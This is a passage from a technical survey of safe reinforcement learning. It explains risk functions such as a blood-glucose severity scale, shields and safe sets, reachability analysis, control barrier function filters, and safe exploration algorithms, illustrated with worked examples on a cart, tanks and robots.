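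Some methods try to compensate for having few examples of bad outcomes. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a statistical model of extremes to the highest costs and trains more often on the rare episodes that produced them. *BCPPO* (2026) trains several cost predictors on different samples of the data and adds a penalty where they disagree. Disagreement indicates that a prediction is poorly supported, but it does not measure the probability of disaster.

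### A worked severity scale: blood glucose

In some applications, harm increases gradually on both sides of a safe range. People with type 1 diabetes must inject insulin to control their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years. Too much can cause hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to coma or death if untreated. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), within a measurable range of about 20 to 600. Distance from the target is a poor guide to danger because the measurable range extends much further above the target than below it.

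Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues (2000), in *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data*, proposed a risk function that corrects for this:

f = 1.509 × [ (ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381 ]

r = 10 f²

BG is the glucose reading in mg/dL. The three constants come from requiring that f have opposite values at 20 and 600, that f have opposite values at 70 and 180, and that r reach 100 at both ends of the range. For a reading of 50, ln BG is 3.912, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.387. So f = 1.509 × (4.387 − 5.381) = −1.50 and r = 22.5. The risk is zero at 112.5, 7.8 at 70 and 7.7 at 180. A drop from 70 to 50 therefore raises the risk as much as a rise from 180 to about 250.

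The equal risk at 70 and 180 is an assumption built into the function, but Kovatchev and colleagues did test the function against real harm. They collected a month of readings from each of 96 adults with diabetes, 43 of whom had needed another person's help for severe hypoglycaemia at least twice in the previous year. For each person they computed a low blood glucose index, the average of r over all readings, with readings above 112.5 counting as zero. The index averaged 5.2 in the group with a history of severe episodes and 2.0 in the other, although the two groups had similar average glucose. The corresponding index for high glucose correlated with a standard blood marker of long-term glucose levels. Neither result shows that a reading of 50 is as bad as one of 250, because the study compared each index with a different kind of harm.

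The index is an average, so it can hide rare disasters too. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, lists an index of up to 1.1 as minimal risk. If one reading in a hundred is 20 mg/dL, the bottom of the scale, and the rest are 112.5 or higher, the index is only 1.0.

### Where profiles come from

Some risk profiles follow from physical limits. Geibel and Wysotzki's main example is a tank that feeds a distillation column. The tank's level and the concentrations of two substances must each stay between a minimum and a maximum. The designer can take such limits from the equipment's specification, but still has to decide how often the process may go outside them.

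Engineers use hazard analysis to find dangers that no single specification lists. They go through the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and trace how the failure could affect people and equipment. For the cart, they might consider a brake that fades when hot, a sensor that reports x too low, or a child on the track. They can do this before any accident has happened, but the analysis includes only the hazards they think of.

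Records of accidents and near misses can show how likely and how severe each kind of harm is. Kovatchev and colleagues used diaries in which patients noted their severe episodes over six months, an average of 2.3 per patient. This works for harm that is common enough to count, but there may be no records of an event like B's disaster.

Experts can supply judgements, such as the clinical target range behind the glucose function. They can also demonstrate safe behaviour without explaining what they are avoiding. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, turned demonstrations directly into a risk function:

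risk(s) = 0 if s is within distance θ of a recorded state, and 1 otherwise

The agent adds small random changes to the demonstrated actions and returns to the demonstrator's behaviour when it reaches an unfamiliar state. The designer does not have to describe any hazards, but the function rates an unfamiliar meadow as no safer than an unfamiliar cliff, and it depends on there being no failures near the recorded states.

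A risk profile can also come from warnings. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) derives written rules from signals that indicate only whether something was dangerous. One rule for a grid world is to treat certain cells like walls and widen the avoided zone after any warning. Giving a warning requires far less information than giving a numerical cost, but somebody or something must still recognise the danger.

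### How profiles fail

The most obvious fault in a risk profile is a missing hazard. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that must carry a box across a room without breaking a vase, scratching the furniture or bumping into people. They call listing every such constraint "both labor-intensive and brittle". In one of their test environments, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it aside reversibly or take a shorter route that leaves it stuck in a corner. A hidden score subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in the corner, but the agent's reward does not include this penalty. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to collect high reward without regard to whether they could move the box back. One possible safeguard is a general preference for reversible actions, which does not require the designer to foresee each hazard.

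A profile can also identify the right hazards and give them the wrong severity. If a designer scored policy B's disaster as 100 instead of 1,000, its average cost would be 0.1, and B would look ten times safer than A. Experts disagree about severities as well. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, which tests insulin controllers trained by reinforcement learning, presents Kovatchev's function alongside a rival by Magni:

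r = 10 × [ 3.35506 × ( (ln BG)^0.8353 − 3.7932 ) ]²

*Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management* refitted Kovatchev's function for people whose glucose drops too low after weight-loss surgery. It uses a narrower target of 70 to 140 mg/dL and the range of a different sensor. The three functions give these risks:

| Reading (mg/dL) | Kovatchev and colleagues | Magni | Refitted for surgery patients |
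|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 | 8.4 |
| 112.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 20.4 |

A controller that minimised the first function would treat 70 and 180 as almost equally good. With Magni's function it would strongly favour 180, and with the refitted one it would favour 70. So a designer who copies a published risk function also copies the assumptions built into it about which patients and which harms matter. Even the zero-risk value is specific to a patient group. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, points out that it is 112.5 for people with diabetes, while a healthy person's fasting glucose is below 100.

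Some hazards depend on history that the agent's state leaves out. Geibel and Wysotzki describe a version of the tank problem in which the agent's state contains only the time. The tank is more likely to overflow if the agent has kept the outflow at zero for several steps, so no function of time alone can give the correct risk. Adding the past actions to the state solves the problem but makes the state much larger.

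Glucose has a similar problem, because a reading of 90 is more dangerous when glucose is falling fast than when it is steady. In an earlier study, Kovatchev and colleagues explained 40% of the variation in future severe episodes using the low index and the patient's history of them. When they later added measures of how quickly the risk rose and fell, they explained 46%.

Harm that accumulates, such as wear or a radiation dose, also depends on history. If an episode has a total cost limit d, the next unit of cost may be acceptable early on and not later. One remedy is to add the unspent fraction z of the budget to the state. It starts at 1 and changes by this rule:

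zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ/d

The agent can then learn to act more cautiously as z falls, but it may still exceed the budget even when it knows what the budget is. Tetteh and Fleming tried this on their navigation task with dense hazards, with a penalty for exceeding the budget, and it failed, as did the other stricter constraints.

### What remains to be learned

An agent that already knows the risks still has to explore, because a risk profile describes what to avoid but not what is worth doing. The cart's agent may know that x ≥ 10 is fatal without knowing which positions earn a reward. In Hans and colleagues' turbine, the designer set the damage threshold in advance, but the agent still had to discover which combination of fuel and humming gave the most power. One learning method, using the data the agent gathered safely, found a policy with an average reward of 1.166, equal to the optimum.

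The dynamics are often unknown too. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank problem, the tank's limits are fixed but its inflows are random. The agent needs no formula for how the inflows vary, because it learns from real or simulated runs how much outflow keeps the tank within its limits.

Safety constraints do not always reduce what an agent learns. Moldovan and Abbeel found that adding them increased the share of squares an agent explored in randomly generated grid worlds, as with the Mars rover.

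The objection is correct only when the designer knows the rewards and the dynamics as well as the risks, because the problem is then planning. If only the rewards are unknown, the agent can work out where an action leads before trying it, and needs to experiment only to learn the rewards.

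## Blocking dangerous actions when the risks and the dynamics are known

When a designer knows both the risks and the dynamics, a program can work out before training which actions are dangerous in each state, and the agent can explore freely among the rest. A shield, which control engineers usually call a safety filter, enforces this by blocking or replacing any action that would take the agent out of the safe set. The safe set contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids harm forever. Most of the difficulty is in finding this set, since checking an action against it is easy.

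### Computing the safe set backwards

The standard computation starts from the failures and works backwards:

1. Remove every failure state.
2. Remove every state in which all available actions lead to removed states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

Each remaining state has at least one action that leads to another remaining state, so an agent can stay among them forever. Every sequence of actions from a removed state ends in failure. The remaining states therefore form the largest possible safe set.

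The cart has 40 harmless states, with x from 0 to 9 and v from 0 to 3. The first pass of step 2 removes three states where even braking takes the cart over the edge: x = 9 with v = 2, x = 8 with v = 3, and x = 9 with v = 3. The second pass removes x = 7 with v = 3, because braking leads to x = 9 with v = 2 and coasting takes the cart over the edge immediately. A third pass removes nothing, which leaves 36 states.

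A formula gives the same answer. A cart that brakes from speed v still travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 positions, so a state is safe exactly when:

x + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9

At x = 5 and v = 3 the left side is 8, so the cart can still stop. If it coasts, it reaches x = 8 at v = 3, where the left side is 11. The shield blocks coasting for this reason, although x = 8 is harmless in itself and a check for the drop one step ahead would find nothing wrong. Braking leads to x = 7 with v = 2, where the left side is again 8, so the shield allows it. Repeating this check for every state produces a simple speed limit:

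| Position x | Highest speed allowed for the next move |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 |
| 7 to 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

An agent that follows this table can choose its other actions at random from the first episode and never go over the edge, as long as it starts in the safe set and the real brakes work as modeled.

When transitions are random, the shield may allow an action only if every possible next state is in the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) uses this definition and requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, whereas a CMDP limits only an average. No action would pass this test under Gaussian noise, so absolute guarantees require disturbances with a known maximum size.

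### Shields from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern sequences of events, not single states. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, wrote such rules in temporal logic, a formal language in which G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". In their main example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and to limit wear the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Part of the last rule is:

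G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) )

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The designer doesn't know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn this.

Besides the rules, the computation needs a coarse model of the environment, called an abstraction, which lists what might happen without giving probabilities. Here the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The program combines the rules and the abstraction into a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks an action. It then removes every state from which the environment could cause a violation whatever the agent did. The resulting shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds at 2 litres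 per second with no outflow would add 6 litres.

A shield can go before the agent and give it a list of allowed actions, or after the agent and replace unsafe ones. A shield placed after the agent also works with a policy that is already trained. In either position, the safety rules hold however badly the agent learns, and the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation under some behaviour the abstraction allows.

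The guarantee fails if the environment does something the abstraction leaves out. The game counts any such event as a win for the agent, so the shield contains no plan for it. If the real pump could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank.

In experiments on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the tank, the shielded agents broke no rules and learned at least as well as the unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its run. These were small problems, and the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute.

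### Reachability and the worst disturbance

Position and speed are usually continuous, so a program can't go through the states one by one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends the backward computation to this case. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system whose state changes at a rate f(x, u, d), where x is the state, u is the control input, and d is a disturbance that stands for everything the model gets wrong. The designer supplies f, a limit on d, and a margin l(x) that is negative in failure states and zero or positive elsewhere.

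The safety value V(x) is the lowest margin the system will ever reach if the controller acts to maximize that minimum and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. For the cart without disturbances, using 9 − x as the margin gives V = 9 − x − v(v − 1)/2. At x = 5 and v = 3, V is 1. Braking keeps it at 1, and coasting lowers it to −2.

For continuous systems, V comes from an equation that a computer solves backwards in time from V(x, T) = l(x), until V stops changing:

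min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of (∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d)) } = 0

The first term keeps V from exceeding the current margin. The second keeps V constant until the margin reaches its lowest point, if both sides play optimally.

The learner may take any action while V is above zero. When V reaches zero, a fallback policy applies the control input that raises V the most. This works because a continuous system can't leave the safe set without crossing its boundary. The cart moves in discrete steps, so its shield has to check the value of the next state instead. At x = 5 and v = 3, V is still 1, but coasting would make it negative at the next step.

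Planning for disturbances shrinks the safe set. Suppose a gust of wind can carry the moving cart one position further at each step. The cart is then sure to be able to stop from v = 3 only if x is at most 4, instead of 6. It may choose full speed for its next move only at x = 0. If the gust can also push a stationary cart, the safe set is empty, because a worst-case wind would eventually blow the cart over the edge from any position.

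The designer therefore has to choose between a generous limit on d, which leaves the learner little room, and a tight one that d may exceed in practice. Fisac and colleagues partly eased this tradeoff. For any α ≥ 0, the controller can also keep the system in the smaller region where V ≥ α, so the guarantee holds if the limit on d is correct along the edge of one such region, even if it is wrong elsewhere. Their system also adjusts the limit as it gathers data. In their experiment, a quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass.

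The main obstacle is computing time. With 100 grid points per dimension, a two-dimensional problem has 10,000 points and a six-dimensional one has 10^12. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous dimensions, but a humanoid robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds.

Neural networks can approximate V in larger problems. Oh and colleagues trained one in a simulator for a car with more than 40 observed quantities. *FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional systems, trains a safety critic, a backup policy and a filter from stored experience. It keeps old unsafe transitions so that later training doesn't erase what the networks learned from them. Such networks need examples of failure, which can be collected safely only in a simulator, and errors in the networks can let a dangerous action through.

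In Oh and colleagues' tests, a filter that relied only on the network's value allowed some violations. Another filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a stop without an accident. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The check catches the network's mistakes, but it needs an accurate simulator that runs fast enough to use at every step.

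### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions avoid the search for the largest safe set. The designer proposes a region to stay in, describes it by a function h that is zero or positive inside, and shows that the controller can always satisfy the condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. h therefore shrinks no faster than e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed a more general form of this condition, in which any suitable increasing function of h can replace αh. Earlier versions required that h never decrease, which needlessly restricted movement in the middle of the region.

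At each step the filter looks for the permitted control input closest to the one that the policy proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For many machines dh/dt depends linearly on u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. With only one constraint, an explicit formula gives the solution. Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly and is 1 metre from a wall to its east, with α equal to 0.5 per second. The policy proposes moving east at 2 metres per second and north at 1. The condition limits the approach to the wall to 0.5 metres per second, so the filter cuts the eastward speed to 0.5 and leaves the northward speed at 1.

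The designer still has to find a suitable h. For the cart, 9 − x − v(v − 1)/2 works because it subtracts the braking distance. The distance to the drop alone would not work because it doesn't account for speed. For complicated machines, there may be no known formula. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines barrier functions with reachability, which can produce a suitable h but takes as much computation as reachability does.

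Limits on motors and brakes can also leave the quadratic program with no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where this can happen, but only for systems with linear dynamics. A common workaround is to penalize constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so that the filter always returns an action, though that action may be unsafe.

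Barrier filters can also be overcautious. When time moves in steps, the condition becomes h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state), with ρ between 0 and 1. At x = 0 and v = 3, the cart has h = 6, and coasting for one step lowers this to 3. A filter with ρ = 0.5 allows that, but one with ρ = 0.7 makes the cart brake, even though the cart could coast and still stop with room to spare.

### A safety layer learned from data

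Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, needed no hand-written model of the dynamics. They considered systems such as data-centre cooling, where a few measured quantities must stay below fixed limits. A small neural network learns from recorded transitions how sensitive each quantity c is to the action a:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here s′ is the next state and g(s) is the network's output. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the safety layer corrects the action by the smallest amount that brings it back:

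a_safe = a − λ g(s), where λ = max( 0, (c(s) + g(s) · a − C) / (g(s) · g(s)) )

Suppose the temperature is 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C, and each unit of computing load adds 2 °C. If the policy proposes one unit, the predicted temperature is 26 °C. Then λ = 1/4, and the layer cuts the load to half a unit. With several limits, the layer applies only the correction with the largest λ, which is right only if at most one limit matters at a time.

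In four simulated tasks that involved steering a ball or a spaceship between walls, agents with the safety layer never touched a wall. Agents that were instead penalized for coming near the walls still hit them at each of the six penalty distances tested. But these results exclude collisions during the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task used to train the network beforehand. Those episodes ended whenever the agent hit a wall. For a real plant, this data would have to come from existing records. Training on episodes in which the agent repeated one random action throughout made the network's predictions more accurate but the safety layer less effective.

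The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it would let the cart coast at x = 5 and v = 3. Dalal and colleagues dealt with momentum by tightening the limits. For example, they kept the ball between 0.1 and 0.9 when the walls were at 0 and 1. For the cart, a limit of x ≤ 6 would leave enough room to stop from full speed, but it would also keep a slow cart out of the last three positions, which it could reach safely.

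### What filtering costs in reward

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest safe set, does not reduce what the agent can achieve. Many researchers have assumed that any filter must reduce it.

A perfect filter doesn't change a policy that always stays safe, so that policy earns the same reward with or without it. The filter corrects every other policy into a safe one. The best reward possible with the filter is therefore the same as the best reward any safe policy can earn. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary environments will also find it in the filtered one, because the agent can treat the filter as part of the environment.

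In the experiments, agents trained with filters matched or exceeded the final return of standard soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, and of the CMDP algorithm CPO. On a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle inside a square wall, the filter that simulated ahead also sped up learning, probably because the agent spent no time on manoeuvres that end in a crash.

An imperfect filter can still greatly reduce the agent's reward. If the only reward is at x = 9, a cart restricted to x ≤ 6 will never collect it. The theorem compares the agent only with policies that never fail, and a policy trained in a CMDP that allows occasional failures may earn more. The theorem also assumes that the filter stays in place after training.

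### Learners that depend on their filter

Removing the shield can be disastrous, because the agent may never have learned what the shield was preventing. Suppose the cart is at x = 5 with v = 3 and the agent chooses to coast. The shield brakes instead, and the agent credits the result to coasting. Since the shield brakes whichever action the agent chooses here, all three actions end up with the same estimated value, and without the shield the agent has no reason to prefer braking, the only safe action.

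Alshiekh and colleagues already recognised this in 2017. They considered penalising the agent for each blocked action, but concluded that the shield had to remain because the final policy might still choose unsafe actions.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used SAC with a barrier filter to train three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles. When they removed the filter after training, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. Besides the confusion over credit, they point out that the filter keeps robots away from near-collisions, so the training data lacks them and the policy never learns how to get out of one.

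An earlier approach hands over control gradually. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, mix the actions of a cautious controller, which plans ahead with an estimated model, and a learner:

a = β(s) · a_cautious + (1 − β(s)) · a_learner

The weight β starts near 1 everywhere and falls in states where the learner's actions are expected to give a higher return. In simulations, the method kept training safe even when the model's parameters were more than 60% off. But a mixture of two actions can be more dangerous than either one. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their actions sends the vehicle straight into it.

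### CBF-RL

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train a policy to work without its filter. During training in a simulator, a barrier filter corrects each velocity that the policy proposes, and the simulator carries out the corrected one. The agent also receives an extra reward, which is zero if the proposal needed no correction and negative otherwise:

r_cbf = min( ∇h · v_policy + αh, 0 ) + exp( −‖v_policy − v_safe‖² / σ² ) − 1

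The first term measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the rest measures how much the filter had to change it. The robot near the wall proposed 2 metres per second when the limit was 0.5, so its first term is −1.5. With σ = 0.5, the value in the paper's navigation task, the rest is almost −1. The agent therefore learns that its choice was bad, without having to hit the wall. Because a simulator moves in time steps, the barrier condition holds only approximately. For a simple velocity-controlled robot, the paper proves that the error approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

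To separate the effects of the filter and the reward, the researchers trained four policies to reach a goal among obstacles on a flat surface. They tested each in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

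When tested without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. Nearly all of the improvement came from the extra reward, since adding the filter during training raised success without a filter by less than one percentage point. The gain was larger, 91.7% against 87.6%, when both training and testing included random disturbances of the robot's motion. The filter helped mainly during training, by preventing violations and speeding up learning. Even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

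The team then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter. The simulator's filter did not have to model the whole body. For obstacles, h was the robot's distance from the nearest one, and for stairs it was the distance from the moving foot to the next riser. The real robot steered around obstacles when its commands would have made it hit them. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, relying on its sense of its own joints and movement. On steps 30 cm high, a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy went up and down them.

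These demonstrations show that the training carries over to real hardware, but the paper gives no failure rates for the robot. The barriers cover only collisions and tripping on risers, so they would not stop the robot from losing its balance in some other way.

### Removing the filter or keeping it

CBF-RL seems to work less well when several robots share a space. Gadipudi and colleagues tested their own version, built on a different learning algorithm. Without the filter, a single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, but with three robots that had momentum, collisions occurred in 23% to 67% of episodes. With four obstacles, the three robots also reached few of their goals. The researchers blame the extra reward, which penalises approaching any obstacle or robot even though every route through a crowd comes close to one.

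Their alternative fills the gap in the data with near-collision states generated by a program. The program computes the filter's action in each state and trains the policy to copy it, so no robot has to enter those states. The policy also learns the value only of actions that robots carried out, which avoids confusion over which action to credit. Restricting value learning in this way reduced collisions from 98.3% to 8.0%, and adding the generated states reduced them to zero. Robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, and small real quadrotors completed 17 of 18 flights without contact.

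For robots that set their velocity directly, the method also limits how far h can fall. If the policy never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than ν, h never falls below −ν/α, however long the robots run. With α = 0.5 per second and an excess of 0.05 metres per second, a robot can intrude at most 10 cm into its safety margin. But training can't guarantee that the excess stays this small in every situation. When the researchers tested policies trained with three robots on groups of sixteen, 7% of episodes had a collision.

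Removing a filter has practical benefits. A joint filter for twenty robots needs the state of every robot and takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 for each robot's policy. Yang, Werner and colleagues add that a filter is hard to run on a real humanoid because the filter needs a good estimate of the robot's state and the sensors are noisy.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns to avoid situations in which the filter would interrupt it. The filter searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none. If even a single failure is unacceptable and the machine can run the filter in deployment, it is better to keep it. In the CBF-RL navigation test, keeping the filter prevented about six of every seven failures, and the policy trained with the extra reward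 still reached its goal 99% of the time.

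## Extending the safe region when the risks are only partly known

A filter needs the safe set, but a designer may know only a small part of it. For example, a rover's operators may trust the flat ground around the landing site and know nothing about the slopes beyond. In that case, the agent can start in the trusted part, measure how dangerous it is there, and infer which neighbouring states are also safe. It then moves into those states and measures again.

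The inference works only if danger changes gradually. Suppose a robot measures a safety margin of 0.6 where it stands, and the designer knows that the margin changes by at most 0.2 per metre. Even in the worst direction, the margin can't fall to zero in less than 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 metres. Every point within 3 metres is therefore safe, although the robot has visited none of them. In general, a measured margin m(s) certifies every state s′ for which:

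m(s) − L · distance(s, s′) > 0

The Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest possible rate of change. If the robot now moves 2.5 metres and measures 0.5, it certifies the next 2.5 metres. If it measures only 0.1, it certifies just the next half metre, which ends at the 3 metres it had already certified.

A designer who sets L too high, say at 0.3, shortens the first certified distance to 2 metres, which slows exploration but does no harm. If L is too low, say 0.1, the robot would certify 6 metres and might walk into danger.

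### Noisy measurements and the way back

With a noisy sensor, the robot can't take 0.6 at face value. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, handled this with an algorithm called SafeOpt. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given the measurements so far, it provides a best estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, and σ is smallest near states the agent has measured. The agent then relies on a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate:

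l(s) = μ(s) − √β · σ(s)

A larger β makes the robot more cautious. If μ is 0.6, σ is 0.1 and √β is 2, the bound is 0.4, so the robot certifies 2 metres instead of 3.

SafeOpt searches for the best setting of a device or treatment while keeping every setting it tries above a safety threshold. Sui and colleagues tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used it to tune a flight controller in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*.

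A tuning program can jump from any setting to any other, but a robot has to travel through the states in between and may not be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* adds these restrictions in an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows the deterministic transitions but not which states are dangerous. It repeats these steps:

1. Certify every state that is close enough to a cleared state, using the lower bound l and the constant L.
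2. Clear a certified state only if the agent can reach it in one move from the states it had already cleared, and can get back to them through certified states.
3. Among the cleared states, find those where a good measurement, equal to the upper bound μ + √β · σ, would certify something new.
4. Travel to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, measure there, and update the Gaussian process.
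5. Stop when no such state is left, or when the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance ε.

Step 2, like Moldovan and Abbeel's rule about returning to the starting state, keeps a rover out of craters it can't climb out of. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies as safe every state that could be certified from the same start using measurements of accuracy ε.

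### When the transitions are unknown too

SafeMDP can check whether the agent can return only because the result of each action is known in advance. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops this requirement. It assumes instead that the same action has similar results in similar states, and that similar actions have similar results in the same state.

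Suppose a robot at position 2.0 jumps forward and lands at 3.0, and the landing points of the same jump differ by at most 1.5 times the difference between starting positions. From 2.2, the same jump must land within 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 of 3.0, between 2.7 and 3.3. If the robot has also made this jump from 2.4 and landed at 3.25, the jump from 2.2 must also land between 2.95 and 3.55, which leaves only 2.95 to 3.3. If that whole interval is already in the safe set, the robot can safely jump from 2.2, and the exact landing point then narrows the predictions for other jumps.

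This guarantee holds with certainty if the environment is deterministic and the two rates of change are correct. The method also needs no safety function, because it counts a state as safe if the robot is certain to be able to return from it to the starting region. For example, a state in which the robot scrapes its paint but can still return counts as safe.

In one test, a simulated robot jumped along a line with firm ground in the middle and deepening mud on both sides, where it could get stuck forever. A robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few jumps. The safe algorithm worked best when it chose the jump expected to remove the most uncertainty per step. A variant that tried to expand the safe set immediately did badly in a second test, on hills. It stayed in one narrow strip near the edge of its region from about its 220th action to its 2,000th and left most of the other side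 unexplored.

Both tests had only one dimension. The boundary that the robot has to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

For systems with random transitions, *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) expands a set of control plans instead of a set of states. Under a permitted plan, the system must be in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment. This condition applies to each moment separately, so the probability of leaving the region at some point during the plan can exceed ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, a different tenth of the runs could be outside the region at each moment.

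### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) expands a set of safe policies. Its agent knows the reward and cost functions but not the dynamics, and must keep the expected cost of every episode within a limit. It learns a model of the dynamics, along with the model's uncertainty, and judges each policy by the highest cost predicted by any model that still fits the data. Suppose the limit is 25, and three plausible models predict that a policy will cost 12, 18 and 27 per episode. The average is 19, but the agent rejects the policy because one model predicts 27. Counting uncertainty as extra cost in this way is called pessimism.

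ActSafe has two phases. In the first, the agent ignores the reward and runs the permitted policy that takes it through the states where its model is least certain. As the model's uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass the pessimistic test and the safe set grows. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to the permitted policy with the highest predicted reward.

A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the cost limit, and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable by expanding the safe region in this way. It assumes smooth dynamics and costs, a model with reliable error estimates, and at least one policy known at the start to be safe.

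The first tests of the method used Gaussian processes on a pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole. Over ten learning episodes, the method incurred no cost, while a version without pessimism broke the constraints. The pessimistic agent earned less reward afterwards.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Simulated robots had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. ActSafe incurred far less cost than three other algorithms, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. In versions where only success earned a reward, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded the cost limit only once, on the goal-reaching task.

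These image-based results exclude a warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which safety did not count. The warm-up, which As and colleagues compare to collecting data under supervision, made up less than 5% of all the data. But at ten actions a second, an untrained robot would operate for over five hours during the warm-up, so the experiments do not show safety from the first step.

### Learning to recover before learning to explore

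A robot can also learn its safe region by practising recovery. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, applied this idea to a cart with a pole and to a drone. In a simulator that could start an episode from any state, they first trained a safety policy whose only task was to return to stable states. A second policy then learned to reach goals, with the safety policy as its fallback.

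The agent switches to and from its safety policy based on an estimate of how many steps that policy would need to reach a stable state, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. For the cart, the safety policy took over when this estimate rose above 70 steps and handed back control when it fell below 30.

The cart's agent made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 exploration steps and the drone's at most 7 in a million, and some runs had none. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent trained without protection. With both thresholds at 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals.

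The number of mistakes varied mostly with the safety policy. One of the cart's pretrained policies allowed no mistakes in three runs, while another allowed more than 25. With thresholds of 70 and 30, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. In a typical case, the networks' estimates of recovery time differed widely just before the failure. A rule that also used this difference might have switched earlier. Both phases used the same simulated environments, so these counts do not include the effect of simulator error.

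### What "zero violation" means

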